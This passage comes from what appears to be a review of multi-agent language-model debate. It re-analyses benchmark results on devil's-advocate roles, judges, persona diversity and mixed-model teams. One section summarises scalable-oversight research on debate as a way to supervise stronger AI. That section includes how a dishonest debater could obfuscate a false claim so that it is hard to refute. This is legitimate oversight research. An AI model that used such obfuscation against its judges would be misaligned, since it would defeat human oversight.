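$$\frac{r}{s} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At Liang's starting accuracy of 26 percent, the debate helps if it corrects wrong answers at more than 0.35 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 60 percent, roughly GPT-3.5's accuracy on the medical questions, the correction rate has to be more than 1.5 times the spoiling rate, and at 90 percent, more than nine times. An opponent that objects to everything therefore gets harder to justify as the underlying model improves.

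The format of the test may also have contributed to the reversal. Smit and colleagues turned the arithmetic questions into multiple choice by offering two answers each, so an agent that had to reject a wrong answer was left with the right one. On a four-option medical question, an agent that rejects a wrong answer and picks at random among the rest is right only a third of the time. This makes the arithmetic test weak evidence for strong opposition. It also had only 50 questions, and each method's best score in the main comparison was between 48 and 56 percent, about what guessing would give.

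The medical result is better evidence, and it counts against the original design because the version that beat Medprompt instructed the devil to agree nearly all the time. Such an agent is more like a critic, who speaks up when something looks wrong, than an opponent.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Human organisations have used appointed opponents for much longer. The Catholic Church introduced the devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. Experiments on human groups suggest that an appointed opponent is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees.

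Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of two of these experiments. In one, groups of four, separated by partitions, used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favoured a low sum and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, the fourth member argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion and others believed the experimenter had asked for it, but they all saw the same arguments on the screen. Those who believed the dissenter was sincere then considered both sides of the case, while those who believed they faced a devil's advocate mostly produced more reasons for their own view.

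Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. The group either didn't know what the advocate really thought, knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the assigned argument, or knew that the advocate privately agreed with it. The script was again the same throughout. Sincere dissent led participants to think of more and better solutions to a management problem. None of the devil's advocates had this effect, not even the one who agreed with the assigned argument, and there was no difference between them.

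People in groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey similarly found that putting people with different opinions in a group countered this tendency more effectively than appointing a devil's advocate did.

These results don't transfer directly to language models. In Nemeth's experiments, the words were the same in every condition, so the difference must have come from what the listeners knew about the speaker. Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* gives the usual explanation, that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A language-model agent's only information about the speaker is in its prompt. If the program pastes in the dissenter's argument without mentioning the role, nothing in the prompt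 distinguishes assigned dissent from sincere dissent, unless the argument itself reveals the role with an opening such as "As the negative side". One could easily test whether models discount an argument with such a label by running the same debate with and without it.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that people also tend to argue badly for positions they don't hold. A language model can write a fluent case for either side, which keeps a debate going but makes the judge's job harder, because the case for the wrong answer may be just as fluent. The same review describes an experiment in which a language model played devil's advocate for teams of people predicting risks and improved their decisions under some conditions.

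For a group of agents, the closest thing to sincere dissent is an agent that reached a different answer before it read the others. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested groups of people in which each person had different information, so that the group could find the best option only by pooling what they knew. Groups that all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found it. Groups that started with different preferences found it more often, even if all those preferences were wrong, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensely. Unlike these people, copies of one model that answer the same question usually have the same facts, so they have less to uncover through longer discussion.

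### Agreeable and combative agents

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight prompts that range from a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", which puts harmony before accuracy. They tested every combination in five-round debates between two agents running on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3-70B. They recommend mixing troublemakers and peacemakers, so that the debate has some tension but can still reach a conclusion.

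The detailed results only weakly support this. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, two Qwen agents scored 83.62 percent without any such prompt. The best of 45 settings scored 83.87 percent, a gain of three questions out of about 1,200. The worst, with two peacemakers, scored 81.98 percent. For Qwen paired with Llama, scores ranged from 78.95 to 82.06 percent, compared with 81.00 percent without the prompts, and the best setting had two troublemakers rather than one of each. Yao and colleagues chose the best settings using the same questions on which they report scores, which further inflates the best results. Even so, none of these settings reached the 85.50 percent that a single Qwen agent scored.

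The choice of prompts mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst settings differed by up to 5.9 points. The safest lesson is to avoid pairing two very agreeable agents.

Adding a judge made a larger difference. Yao and colleagues kept the ordinary debaters, with no assigned sides, and had a Qwen judge choose between their answers at the end.

| Two Qwen debaters | One agent | No judge | With a judge |
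|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 66.46% | 66.60% | 71.10% |
| CommonsenseQA | 85.50% | 83.62% | 86.65% |

When two agents still disagree, neither answer has a majority, so part of the judge's contribution is to break ties. With three Qwen debaters, which can reach a majority without a judge, adding one gained only 0.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.5 on CommonsenseQA.

When exactly one of the two debaters started with the right answer, five rounds of debate and a judge did only somewhat better than chance. Picking one of the opening answers at random would fail on half of these questions, while debate with a judge failed on between 35.5 and 45.8 percent, across the two datasets and the different pairs of models. Prompting the judge to be more or less agreeable hardly changed its accuracy.

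### Opposing answers before a weaker judge

Some AI safety research takes forced opposition further by assigning each debater an answer to defend. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two agents argue for different answers, and training rewards the one the judge believes. The researchers hoped that lying in such a debate would be harder than exposing a lie.

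In the coat example, a debater defending 200 euros would have to claim at some point that the 20 percent cut takes 40 euros off the raised price. Its opponent would need to attack only that claim, and the judge would need to check only whether 20 percent of 240 is 40. A judge can thus settle a long argument by checking one step. Irving and colleagues showed that, in an idealised version with perfect debaters, this greatly extends what a judge with limited time can decide. (In complexity theory terms, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, whereas checking a single written proof covers only NP.) In their small experiment, an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit was 59.4 percent accurate without debate and 88.9 percent accurate when two debaters chose the pixels.

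Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters had read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without one. When weaker models judged, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. Optimising the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasiveness helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more than the opponent.

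Much of that gain could come from the judges' lack of information, since the debaters could quote a text the judges had never seen. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered more kinds of task. On all of them, debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. But debate clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. In most multi-agent debates, the debaters and the judge have the same information, and on tasks of that kind, such as mathematics, results were mixed.

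*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that people assessed disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after reading two opposed AI advisers than after reading one. Under the original theory of debate, a dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many parts that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side can still win with a similar amount of computation, given certain assumptions about how stable the argument is.

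Debaters assigned different answers, such as 192 and 200, can't agree too early because they have to keep defending those answers through the last round. The debate's accuracy is therefore the judge's accuracy. A wrong answer wins if the judge alone accepts it, whereas in an ordinary debate most of the agents have to accept it.

In these experiments, unlike in ordinary debates, the experimenters also make sure that one of the assigned answers is right. Without an answer key, a designer who assigns positions may assign two wrong ones.

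Judges can also favor one side. When Liang and colleagues ran all three roles on GPT-4, the judge sided with the negative 124 times and with the affirmative 67 times, with nine ties. They think this helped, because the first answer to a trick question is usually wrong. But the negative side also speaks last, so the experiment can't show whether the judge favored it because it was right more often or because it spoke last. On questions where the first answer is usually right, favoring the negative would do harm.

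Still, the debaters seem to matter more than the judge. With GPT-3.5 in all three roles, the translations scored 3.69 on average. Replacing the judge with Vicuna-13B, a much weaker open model, lowered the average to 3.47, while replacing the two debaters instead lowered it to 3.25. A designer with one strong model and one weak one should probably use the strong one for the debaters, provided the two models don't share the same misconceptions.

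### Choosing a model for each role

A model that is good at answering questions isn't necessarily good at every role in a debate. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from RealWorldQA, a set of questions about photographs. Pixtral, a model from Mistral, scored 70.25 percent alone but 62.24 percent when it played both sides and the judge. Claude 3.5 scored lower than Pixtral alone, at 63.61 percent, but slightly higher in the same three roles, at 63.39 percent.

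Zhang and colleagues therefore have the models audition for roles before debating each question. Each model writes a sample contribution for each role. All the models, including the one that wrote it, then score each contribution from 1 to 5 on criteria specific to the role, such as accuracy for the affirmative side. The model with the highest average gets the role, and one model can get several.

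In one audition for the negative side, a model agreed with the affirmative's wrong answer and scored 2. Another model disputed that answer, gave the correct one and scored 5. If the first model had been permanently assigned to the negative side, the debate would have had no opposition on this question, despite the role's name.

The method was tested with Claude, Pixtral and Amazon's Nova Premier on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. One kind of debate had opposing sides and a judge, and in the other the roles were different methods of reasoning.

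| Who fills the roles | Opposing sides and a judge | Different reasoning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral in every role | 44.64% | 50.45% |
| Nova in every role | 52.46% | 54.46% |
| Claude in every role | 54.24% | 58.93% |
| Three random assignments | 50.67%, 52.23%, 55.58% | 53.57%, 58.26%, 60.27% |
| Chosen for each question | 59.15% | 66.29% |

Assigning models to roles by audition beat the best single-model team by 4.9 and 7.4 points. Mixing models doesn't by itself explain the gain, because random assignments did slightly worse on average than using Claude in every role. The abstract lists gains of "up to 74.8%", but the largest relative gain in these results is 32.5%, over the all-Pixtral team.

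It is less clear how much a fixed assignment really loses. Three models can fill three roles in 27 ways, and Zhang and colleagues tried at most six of them for each kind of debate. A designer with some sample questions could test all 27 and keep the best, which might close part of the gap without auditions.

The auditions also add many model calls. With three models and three roles, they take nine contributions and, if a model scores all the candidates for a role together, nine reviews before the debate begins. The contributions for the affirmative side are already answers to the question from three different models, and the reviewers have scored them for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the top-scoring answer was right, or how accurate a vote with the same number of calls would have been, so most of the gain could come from the auditions rather than the debate.

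## Mixing different models

Personas and roles don't correct a model's misconceptions. A model from another developer has different weights and may not have the same misconceptions, so it can introduce the answer 192 into the debate about the coat when that answer would otherwise never come up.

Changing an agent's model also changes how good the agent is, usually by much more than changing its persona does. A designer who replaces a copy of the best model with a different model loses accuracy and gains some independence, but how much independence is hard to predict because different models still share many mistakes.

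ReConcile (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) is an early design of this kind. Different models discuss a question at a "round table" and then vote, and the votes of more confident agents count for more. Suppose two agents price the coat at 200 euros with 40 percent confidence each, and a third prices it at 192 with 90 percent confidence. In an ordinary vote 200 wins, but if each vote is weighted by confidence, 192 wins by 0.9 to 0.8.

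Such weighting helps only if confident agents are more often right. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had small open models give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer. Before any exchange, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 99.1 when it was right and 97.6 when it was wrong, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 90.5 and 88.9. In a team that mixed the two, weighting by raw confidence would mostly favor Qwen, whether or not it was right.

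### Drawing each reply from a pool of models

The best-known case for mixing models comes from a paper that is otherwise critical of debate, *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*). They ran five debate designs on nine tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming with each of four models, which gave 36 comparisons per design. No design significantly beat a single agent that reasoned step by step in more than five of them. Du and colleagues' procedure won five and lost fifteen, and Liang and colleagues' design with opposing sides won none. A majority vote over answers from one model did better still in most of the cases where a vote was possible.

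The agents in these debates all ran on the same model, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that this was the problem. Their remedy, Heter-MAD, works with any debate design:

1. Choose a pool of models and give model $i$ a probability $p_i$, so that the probabilities add up to one.
2. Run the debate with its usual prompts, roles and voting rule.
3. Whenever an agent has to write a reply, draw a model at random according to these probabilities and let it write that reply.

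An agent is therefore not tied to one model. It may open the debate with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and continue with Llama 3.1 70B, whose prompt then presents GPT-4o-mini's answer as Llama's own. The draw also gives some debates little variety. With three agents and two equally likely models, all three opening answers come from the same model a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). Assigning each agent a fixed model would avoid this.

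The experiments used those two models with equal probability. The table gives average accuracy over the nine tests. Exchange-of-Thought gives its agents different working traits, such as attention to detail, and AgentVerse can change its agents' roles as the work proceeds.

| Debate design | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Average of the two | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' procedure | 74.3% | 69.9% | 72.1% | 76.7% |
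| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 72.1% | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixing models improved every design by 2.7 to 8.2 percent relative to the average of the two single-model teams. Compared with the GPT-4o-mini team, the better of the two on average, three of the mixed teams gained 2.4, 2.3 and 0.3 points, and one lost 1.7 points.

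Whether mixing models appears to help depends on the baseline. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the GPT-4o-mini team scored 75.4 percent using Du and colleagues' procedure, the Llama team 57.3 and the mixed team 71.1. The paper counts this as a gain of 7.2 percent over the average of the two single-model teams, and of 29.3 percent over the average of the two models reasoning alone. But the mixed team scored 4.3 points lower than the GPT-4o-mini team, so anyone with access to both models would have done better using only GPT-4o-mini.

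The mixed teams look even weaker compared with methods that don't use debate. GPT-4o-mini alone, reasoning step by step, averaged 77.0 percent on the nine tests, slightly above the best mixed debate. On the seven tests where a vote was possible, a vote among GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 80.4 percent and the best mixed debate averaged 80.0. The debate scored higher on only two of the seven. The comparison is a little unfair to debate, because the single agent's prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and Du and colleagues' debate procedure didn't. Both ordinary and mixed debates improved when Zhang and colleagues added that instruction.

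### Better than which model?

Suppose a strong and a weak model answer the same questions. Only the strong one solves a share $b$ of them, and only the weak one solves a share $c$. A mixed team solves everything that both can solve, nothing that neither can, and a share $f$ of the questions on which exactly one succeeds. Its lead over the average of the two models is then

$$(b+c)\left(f-\tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

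and its lead over the strong model is

$$f(b+c)-b.$$

The team beats the average of the two models' scores if it picks the right side of a disagreement more than half the time, since tossing a coin between their answers would match the average. To beat the strong model, it has to pick the right side more often than $b/(b+c)$, which is how often the strong model is right when only one of them is. Suppose both models solve the same 50 percent of the questions, the strong one alone solves another 20 percent, and the weak one alone solves another 10 percent. The strong model then scores 70 and the weak one 60. A team that resolves 60 percent of the disagreements correctly scores 68, which is above the average of 65 but below the strong model's score. It would have to resolve more than two thirds of them correctly to make the weak model worth including.

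Zhang and colleagues sorted their questions in this way and found that the mixed team's improvement came mainly from questions that only one of the single-model teams had solved. This fits the idea that the models complement each other, but it doesn't show whether $f$ was high enough to justify including the weaker model.

A mixed team may still be worth using even if it loses to the best model on many tests, because the best model may change from one test to the next. With Du and colleagues' procedure, the mixed team beat the better single-model team on only four of the nine tests, but it had the highest average because Llama did better on some tests and GPT-4o-mini on others.

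Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found much the same with different models. In *HCP-MAD*, they ran Heter-MAD with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-32B on six tests. It beat the better single-model debate for that test on two of the six, by a point or less, and lost on the other four. Its average was still the highest, at 79.7 percent, against 79.0 for Qwen's debates and 77.7 for Llama's. A mixed team may therefore be a reasonable hedge for a designer who doesn't know what kind of question will come next, though there is less need for one if the designer can test the models on a sample of questions.

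A mixed group of models can also be fairly compared with the best model working without debate. Mixture-of-Agents (2024) has models write new answers after seeing other models' answers, on the theory that even a weaker model's answer can help. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) examines a simpler alternative, using the whole budget to sample the best model repeatedly and combining the results. This gives up any independence the other models would have added, but avoids their lower accuracy.

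Neither comparison shows whether the discussion helped. Testing that requires comparing the debate with a vote by the same mixed team without discussion. Zhang and colleagues' results for Heter-MAD don't include such a vote, so the gains they report could come entirely from pooling two models' answers.

### Strong agents with weak partners

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared each team's vote before and after the debate. They combined GPT-4o-mini with two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the three models scored 82.6, 55.6 and 34.0 percent alone, respectively. Each team had three agents, which answered independently and then debated for two rounds. The scores are averages over five samples of 100 questions per test.

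| Team | CommonsenseQA, before → after | MMLU, before → after | GSM8K, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
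| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 15 of the 21 cases, although the debate used nine replies and the vote only three. It fell even in teams where strong agents outnumbered weak ones. Two GPT-4o-mini agents with one Mistral agent lost accuracy on all three tests, but by at most 2.2 points. That is about the size of the sampling error, so each loss is weak evidence on its own. Two Llama agents with one Mistral agent lost much more, between 6.8 and 8.2 points, which is roughly twice as much as three Llama agents lost.

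Mixing models didn't prevent harmful debates, but it didn't make debates worse on average. The mixed teams lost an average of 3.4 points on CommonsenseQA and 3.2 on MMLU, and gained 0.4 on GSM8K. The three single-model teams lost an average of 3.4, 4.1 and 0.1 points on the same benchmarks.

Mixing did lower accuracy at the start. A group of one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Mistral agents scored 65.8 percent on MMLU by voting before the debate and 58.8 percent after it, almost 24 points below GPT-4o-mini alone. Only one of the 21 mixed debates did better than a plain vote among three copies of GPT-4o-mini, by 0.6 points.

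Some of the gains are also hard to interpret. The team with one agent of each kind gained 5.6 points on MMLU, but its starting score was oddly low. Before the debate, its vote was right 57.8 percent of the time, 8 points less than the vote of the team with one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Mistral agents, although that team had a weaker Mistral agent in place of the Llama agent. Three different models can easily give three different answers, and the tie-breaking rule could explain the low score. If so, the debate may have helped mainly by reducing the number of ties.

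Wynn and colleagues found that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent had given it, which is the position a strong model is in when its partners share a mistake. They tried to counter this by telling the agents to maximise a payoff earned only for right answers, but the agents still switched from right to wrong about as often, and in many cases more often.

### Small models in mixed teams

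Including a weak model in the pool doesn't always lower a mixed team's score much. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three debate designs on text and image questions, using three agents drawn from a pool of small open models. On the image questions, using Du and colleagues' debate procedure, a team made up only of the weakest model scored 29.3 percent, and a team made up only of the best model scored 62.6. The mixed team scored 61.9, almost as high as the best model's team, even though its pool included a very weak model. A vote over five answers from InternVL3-8B, one of the stronger models, averaged 59.9 percent on the same tests.

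Running three models is still hardly worth the trouble if the team only matches the best one. Across the six combinations of design and question type, the mixed team beat the best single-model team once, tied once and fell short four times, by between 0.7 and 4.9 points. It won on image questions in Liang and colleagues' design, scoring 49.6 percent against 46.0. But in Li and colleagues' main results, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages 49.5 percent with the same design on the same tests, which would shrink the lead to 0.1 points. The two sets of figures also differ elsewhere by up to a few points, in both directions, so small gaps between teams mean little here.

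Bertalanič and Fortuna used larger teams. In their main experiment, ten copies of one model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In one version, each copy read all the others' reasoning, while in a control it saw only its own previous answers. A vote decided the final answer in both versions. The tests were GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into school-level word problems, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

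Revising alone gave better results than debate for all three models on both tests. The gap ranged from 1.7 to 27.6 points, though for Llama it was small enough to be chance. Debate also used from two to more than three times as many tokens. In a further control on GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.2 percent when its agents read reasoning about unrelated problems and 58.8 percent when they read their peers' work on the question. Debate did increase agreement on MMLU-Hard, where 90.1 percent of Qwen's agents ended up with the team's most common answer, compared with 81.7 percent when they worked alone, but accuracy was six points lower.

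An appendix reports results for five agents on each of two models. It makes four comparisons between debates and four between teams whose agents revised alone. In three of each four, the mixed team did worse than a team made up only of its best member's model. The next table puts these debates beside some of the earlier results and compares each mixed team with several others. The last column shows the same mix of models with no exchange between agents, who only voted on their opening answers in Wynn and colleagues' test and revised alone before voting in Bertalanič and Fortuna's.

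| Mixed team and test | Mixed debate | Average of the models' own debates | Best model's own debate | Same mix, no exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 70B, nine tests (Zhang and colleagues) | 76.7% | 72.1% | 74.3% | not reported |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini and 1 Llama 8B, MMLU (Wynn and colleagues) | 81.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini and 2 Llama 8B, GSM8K (Wynn and colleagues) | 92.8% | 89.3% | 94.4% | 88.4% |
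| Qwen and Llama 8B, GSM-Hard (Bertalanič and Fortuna) | 33.7% | 49.1% | 58.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen and Llama 8B, MMLU-Hard (Bertalanič and Fortuna) | 48.3% | 52.9% | 60.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 8B and Ministral, GSM-Hard (Bertalanič and Fortuna) | 62.0% | 30.0% | 39.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 8B and Ministral, MMLU-Hard (Bertalanič and Fortuna) | 48.0% | 53.5% | 62.0% | 54.5% |

Whether a mixed-model debate counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. On MMLU, two GPT-4o-mini agents and a Llama agent beat the average of the single-model teams by 11 points. Yet they would have done better without the Llama agent, and better still if they had voted at the start and skipped the debate. On GSM8K, with one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents, discussion raised the score by 4.4 points over the opening vote, but a team of only GPT-4o-mini agents still scored higher.

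The drop for Qwen and Llama on GSM-Hard, from 58.8 to 33.7 percent, is the most striking figure in the table and probably the least reliable. Before the agents exchanged answers, at least one of the ten mixed agents was right on only 19.3 percent of the questions, compared with 39.7 percent for ten copies of Qwen and 45.3 percent for ten copies of Llama. Even one Qwen agent was right 25.6 percent of the time, and adding agents can't make it less likely that at least one is right. The sample explains some of this, since Qwen's figures cover 1,017 questions and the mixed team answered 100, but Llama's figures also come from 100. The mixed team also scored only 35.0 percent when its agents revised without seeing one another's answers, which was lower than either single-model team in that condition. Something in the set-up other than the debate may therefore have lowered its scores.

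Llama and Ministral gave the opposite result on the same test. Their debate reached 62.0 percent, far above the 39.3 and 20.7 percent of the two models' own debates and 12 points above the same team without exchange. Here the discussion does seem to have produced something that neither model nor a vote could. It didn't happen again on MMLU-Hard, where the same pair fell below even the average of their models' teams. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe these tests as single runs and call for more combinations. (A score of 33.7 percent can't come from one run of 100 questions, so there may have been more than one.)

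Mixing models didn't stop the agents from converging on the same answers, either. By the last round, between 65 and 85 percent of the agents in the mixed teams held the answer that had been most common among their peers, about the same share as in most single-model teams. This includes agents who had that answer all along, so it doesn't measure conformity alone. The loss of right answers is clearer evidence. On MMLU-Hard, at least one agent in the Qwen and Llama team started with the right answer on 74.7 percent of the questions. After the debate, that share fell to 65.0 percent, while among agents that revised alone it rose to 81.3 percent.

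All these teams used models that are small or, by the standards of late 2026, old. Leading models may be less likely to abandon correct answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested ten copies of Qwen3-8B set to reason at length before answering, and only 2 to 6 percent of their answers changed in each round of debate. Debate raised their score on MMLU-Hard from 86 to 90 percent and lowered it on GSM-Hard from 73 to 72 percent. This test used a single small model and 100 questions per benchmark, so it is weak evidence about a mix of leading models, whose mistakes may also overlap more than those of weaker models.

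### Agreement between unlike models as a signal

Using different models can also be useful before the debate starts. If two models that make different mistakes give the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right than if two copies of one model agree.

Suppose two different models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 55, exactly one is right on 30, and both are wrong on 15, with the same wrong answer on eight of those. They agree on 63 questions and are right on 55 of them, or 87 percent. Two copies of one model might also score 70 each, but both be right on 66 questions and give the same wrong answer on 24. They agree on 90 questions but are right on only 73 percent of them, so the second copy's agreement adds very little evidence that the first copy's answer is correct.

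Liu and colleagues built their system, HCP-MAD, on this idea. It uses little computation on questions where two different models agree and more where they disagree.

1. Two agents on different models answer independently. If the answers match, the system returns that answer and stops.
2. If the answers differ, the agents read and criticise each other's reasoning, round by round, until they agree.
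3. The system breaks off the debate if the agents swap answers twice in a row, if both stick to different answers for two rounds, or if they reach the maximum number of rounds.
4. More agents then join. Some answer from scratch, a larger number review a summary of the debate, and a weighted vote decides.

In step one the agents haven't influenced each other, so they can agree on a wrong answer only if both models make the same mistake independently. In step two one agent may adopt the other's answer without good reason, and the system treats that agreement the same as agreement in step one.

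The experiments used Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Liu and colleagues report that when the two models agreed, their shared answer was right more than 75 percent of the time. Whether that improves on a single model depends on the test. Alone, the models scored 43 and 49 percent on the graduate-level questions of GPQA, so 75 percent would be a large improvement. They scored 88 and 91 percent on the word problems of GSM8K, where an accuracy barely above 75 percent would be worse than using either model alone.

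Using the same two models, the full system scored 54.0 percent on GPQA against Heter-MAD's 50.5, and 85.2 against 81.0 on a set of 500 competition problems. It also beat the better model's vote on these tests, by 7.1 and 2.8 points, but on CommonsenseQA it finished 0.3 points behind Qwen's vote. The system differs from a single-model vote in several ways, including the extra agents it adds for hard questions, so we can't attribute all of the gain to mixing models.

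### Learning when to overturn a majority

When three different models still disagree two to one after a debate, the majority is more likely to be right than the lone agent. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected debates on 1,754 questions from six tests, using three agents with different personas and models from different vendors. The agents ended with a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those, or 25.5 percent. The majority vote was right on 74.3 percent of all questions. Overturning it only in those 175 cases would have raised this to 84.3 percent.

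Such a rule is hard to find because each correct majority it overturns cancels out the gain from one correct minority it recovers. He and colleagues first had a language model read each debate and decide, but this lowered accuracy. They suggest that the judge shares the debaters' blind spots. They then trained a small classifier, which combines many simple decision trees, to estimate from the debate record how likely the lone agent is to be right.

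The classifier uses 22 features of each debate. Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the lone agent kept its position throughout and whether it introduced new arguments. Four describe the pattern of votes, such as the number of different answers at the start. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which is given the debate but not the right answer. It scores the reasoning on each side and notes whether the minority found an error in the majority's argument. The program overturns the vote only if the estimated probability exceeds a threshold.

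Of the overturned votes that changed whether the answer was right, 81.2 percent went from wrong to right. He and colleagues report a net gain on all six tests and in all twenty repetitions with different random seeds.

These gains may be less reliable than they look because of how the researchers set the threshold. For each test, they chose the value that gave the highest net gain on the classifier's predictions while keeping at least 95 percent of the correct majorities. A threshold high enough to overturn nothing would give a net gain of zero, so if the reported gains come from the same predictions, the positive result on every test is partly due to this selection. Using the method on new questions also requires a few hundred split votes with known answers to train it on, and assumes that the agents will argue in the same way when the answers are unknown.

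## Personas and mixed models tested side by side

Many debate systems, including the one by He and colleagues, vary the agents' models and personas at the same time. If such a team does well, nobody can tell which difference helped. Motger and colleagues call for experiments that separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of debating.

Two studies from 2026 vary personas and models separately within one design. Yang, Qu and colleagues, in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, conclude that a few different agents do as well as many copies of the same agent. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that diversity isn't what makes debate work, whether it comes from personas, temperatures or models. The studies conflict less than their opposite conclusions suggest, because they compare their teams with different baselines.

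### Adding one difference at a time

Yang and colleagues ran three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on seven tests, including word problems, formal logic, medicine and everyday reasoning. Teams of 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 agents either voted on their opening answers or debated for four rounds.

The table shows each kind of team's highest average score across the seven tests, at any team size. For teams that run on one model, each score is the average of the scores for a Qwen team, a Llama team and a Mistral team.

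| Team | Highest vote | Highest debate |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Mixed models, no personas | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Mixed models, different personas | 76.9% | 77.4% |

In debates, personas added 0.6 points to the scores of single-model teams and 6.1 points to those of mixed teams. Mixing models added 5.9 points without personas and 11.4 with them. Yang and colleagues put the most emphasis on the result that two agents differing in both model and persona reached 67.9 percent, a higher score than sixteen copies of one model without personas.

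Debate itself contributed little. It leads the vote in the last row by 0.6 points, although a debate among twelve agents over four rounds takes at least 48 replies and the largest vote took 16. Even that lead is doubtful, because the paper's test-by-test scores average 78.5 percent for the vote of twelve fully diverse agents and 77.4 percent for their debate. By the same scores, the vote was ahead at every team size, by 1.1 to 4.6 points. These experiments therefore support making the team more varied, but not having it debate.

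### Counting distinct replies

Yang and colleagues think copies stop helping because they keep writing similar replies. To measure this, they introduce $K^*$, which estimates how many distinct replies a team has produced. They convert each reply, including its reasoning, into a list of numbers, as Reza did with debaters' final positions. The cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

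For $n$ replies, these similarities form an $n \times n$ matrix. Dividing it by $n$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ add up to one. Each eigenvalue is the share of the team's text that lies along one independent direction. Then

$$K^* = 2^{-\sum_j \lambda_j \log_2 \lambda_j}.$$

With two agents whose replies have similarity $c$, the eigenvalues are $(1+c)/2$ and $(1-c)/2$, and $K^*$ ranges from 1 for identical replies to 2 for unrelated ones. If $c$ is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05 and $K^*$ is about 1.22, so the second reply adds roughly a fifth of what an unrelated reply would.

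$K^*$ is convenient because a designer can compute it without an answer key. But it compares texts rather than answers, so the accountant and the shopkeeper who both price the coat at 200 euros could have a higher $K^*$ than two plainly worded replies that give 200 and 192.

The debates on ARC, a set of school science questions, show that this matters.

| Team | Accuracy in debate | $K^*$ |
|---|---|---|
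| One model, no personas | 81.6% | 1.20 |
| One model, different personas | 81.0% | 1.35 |
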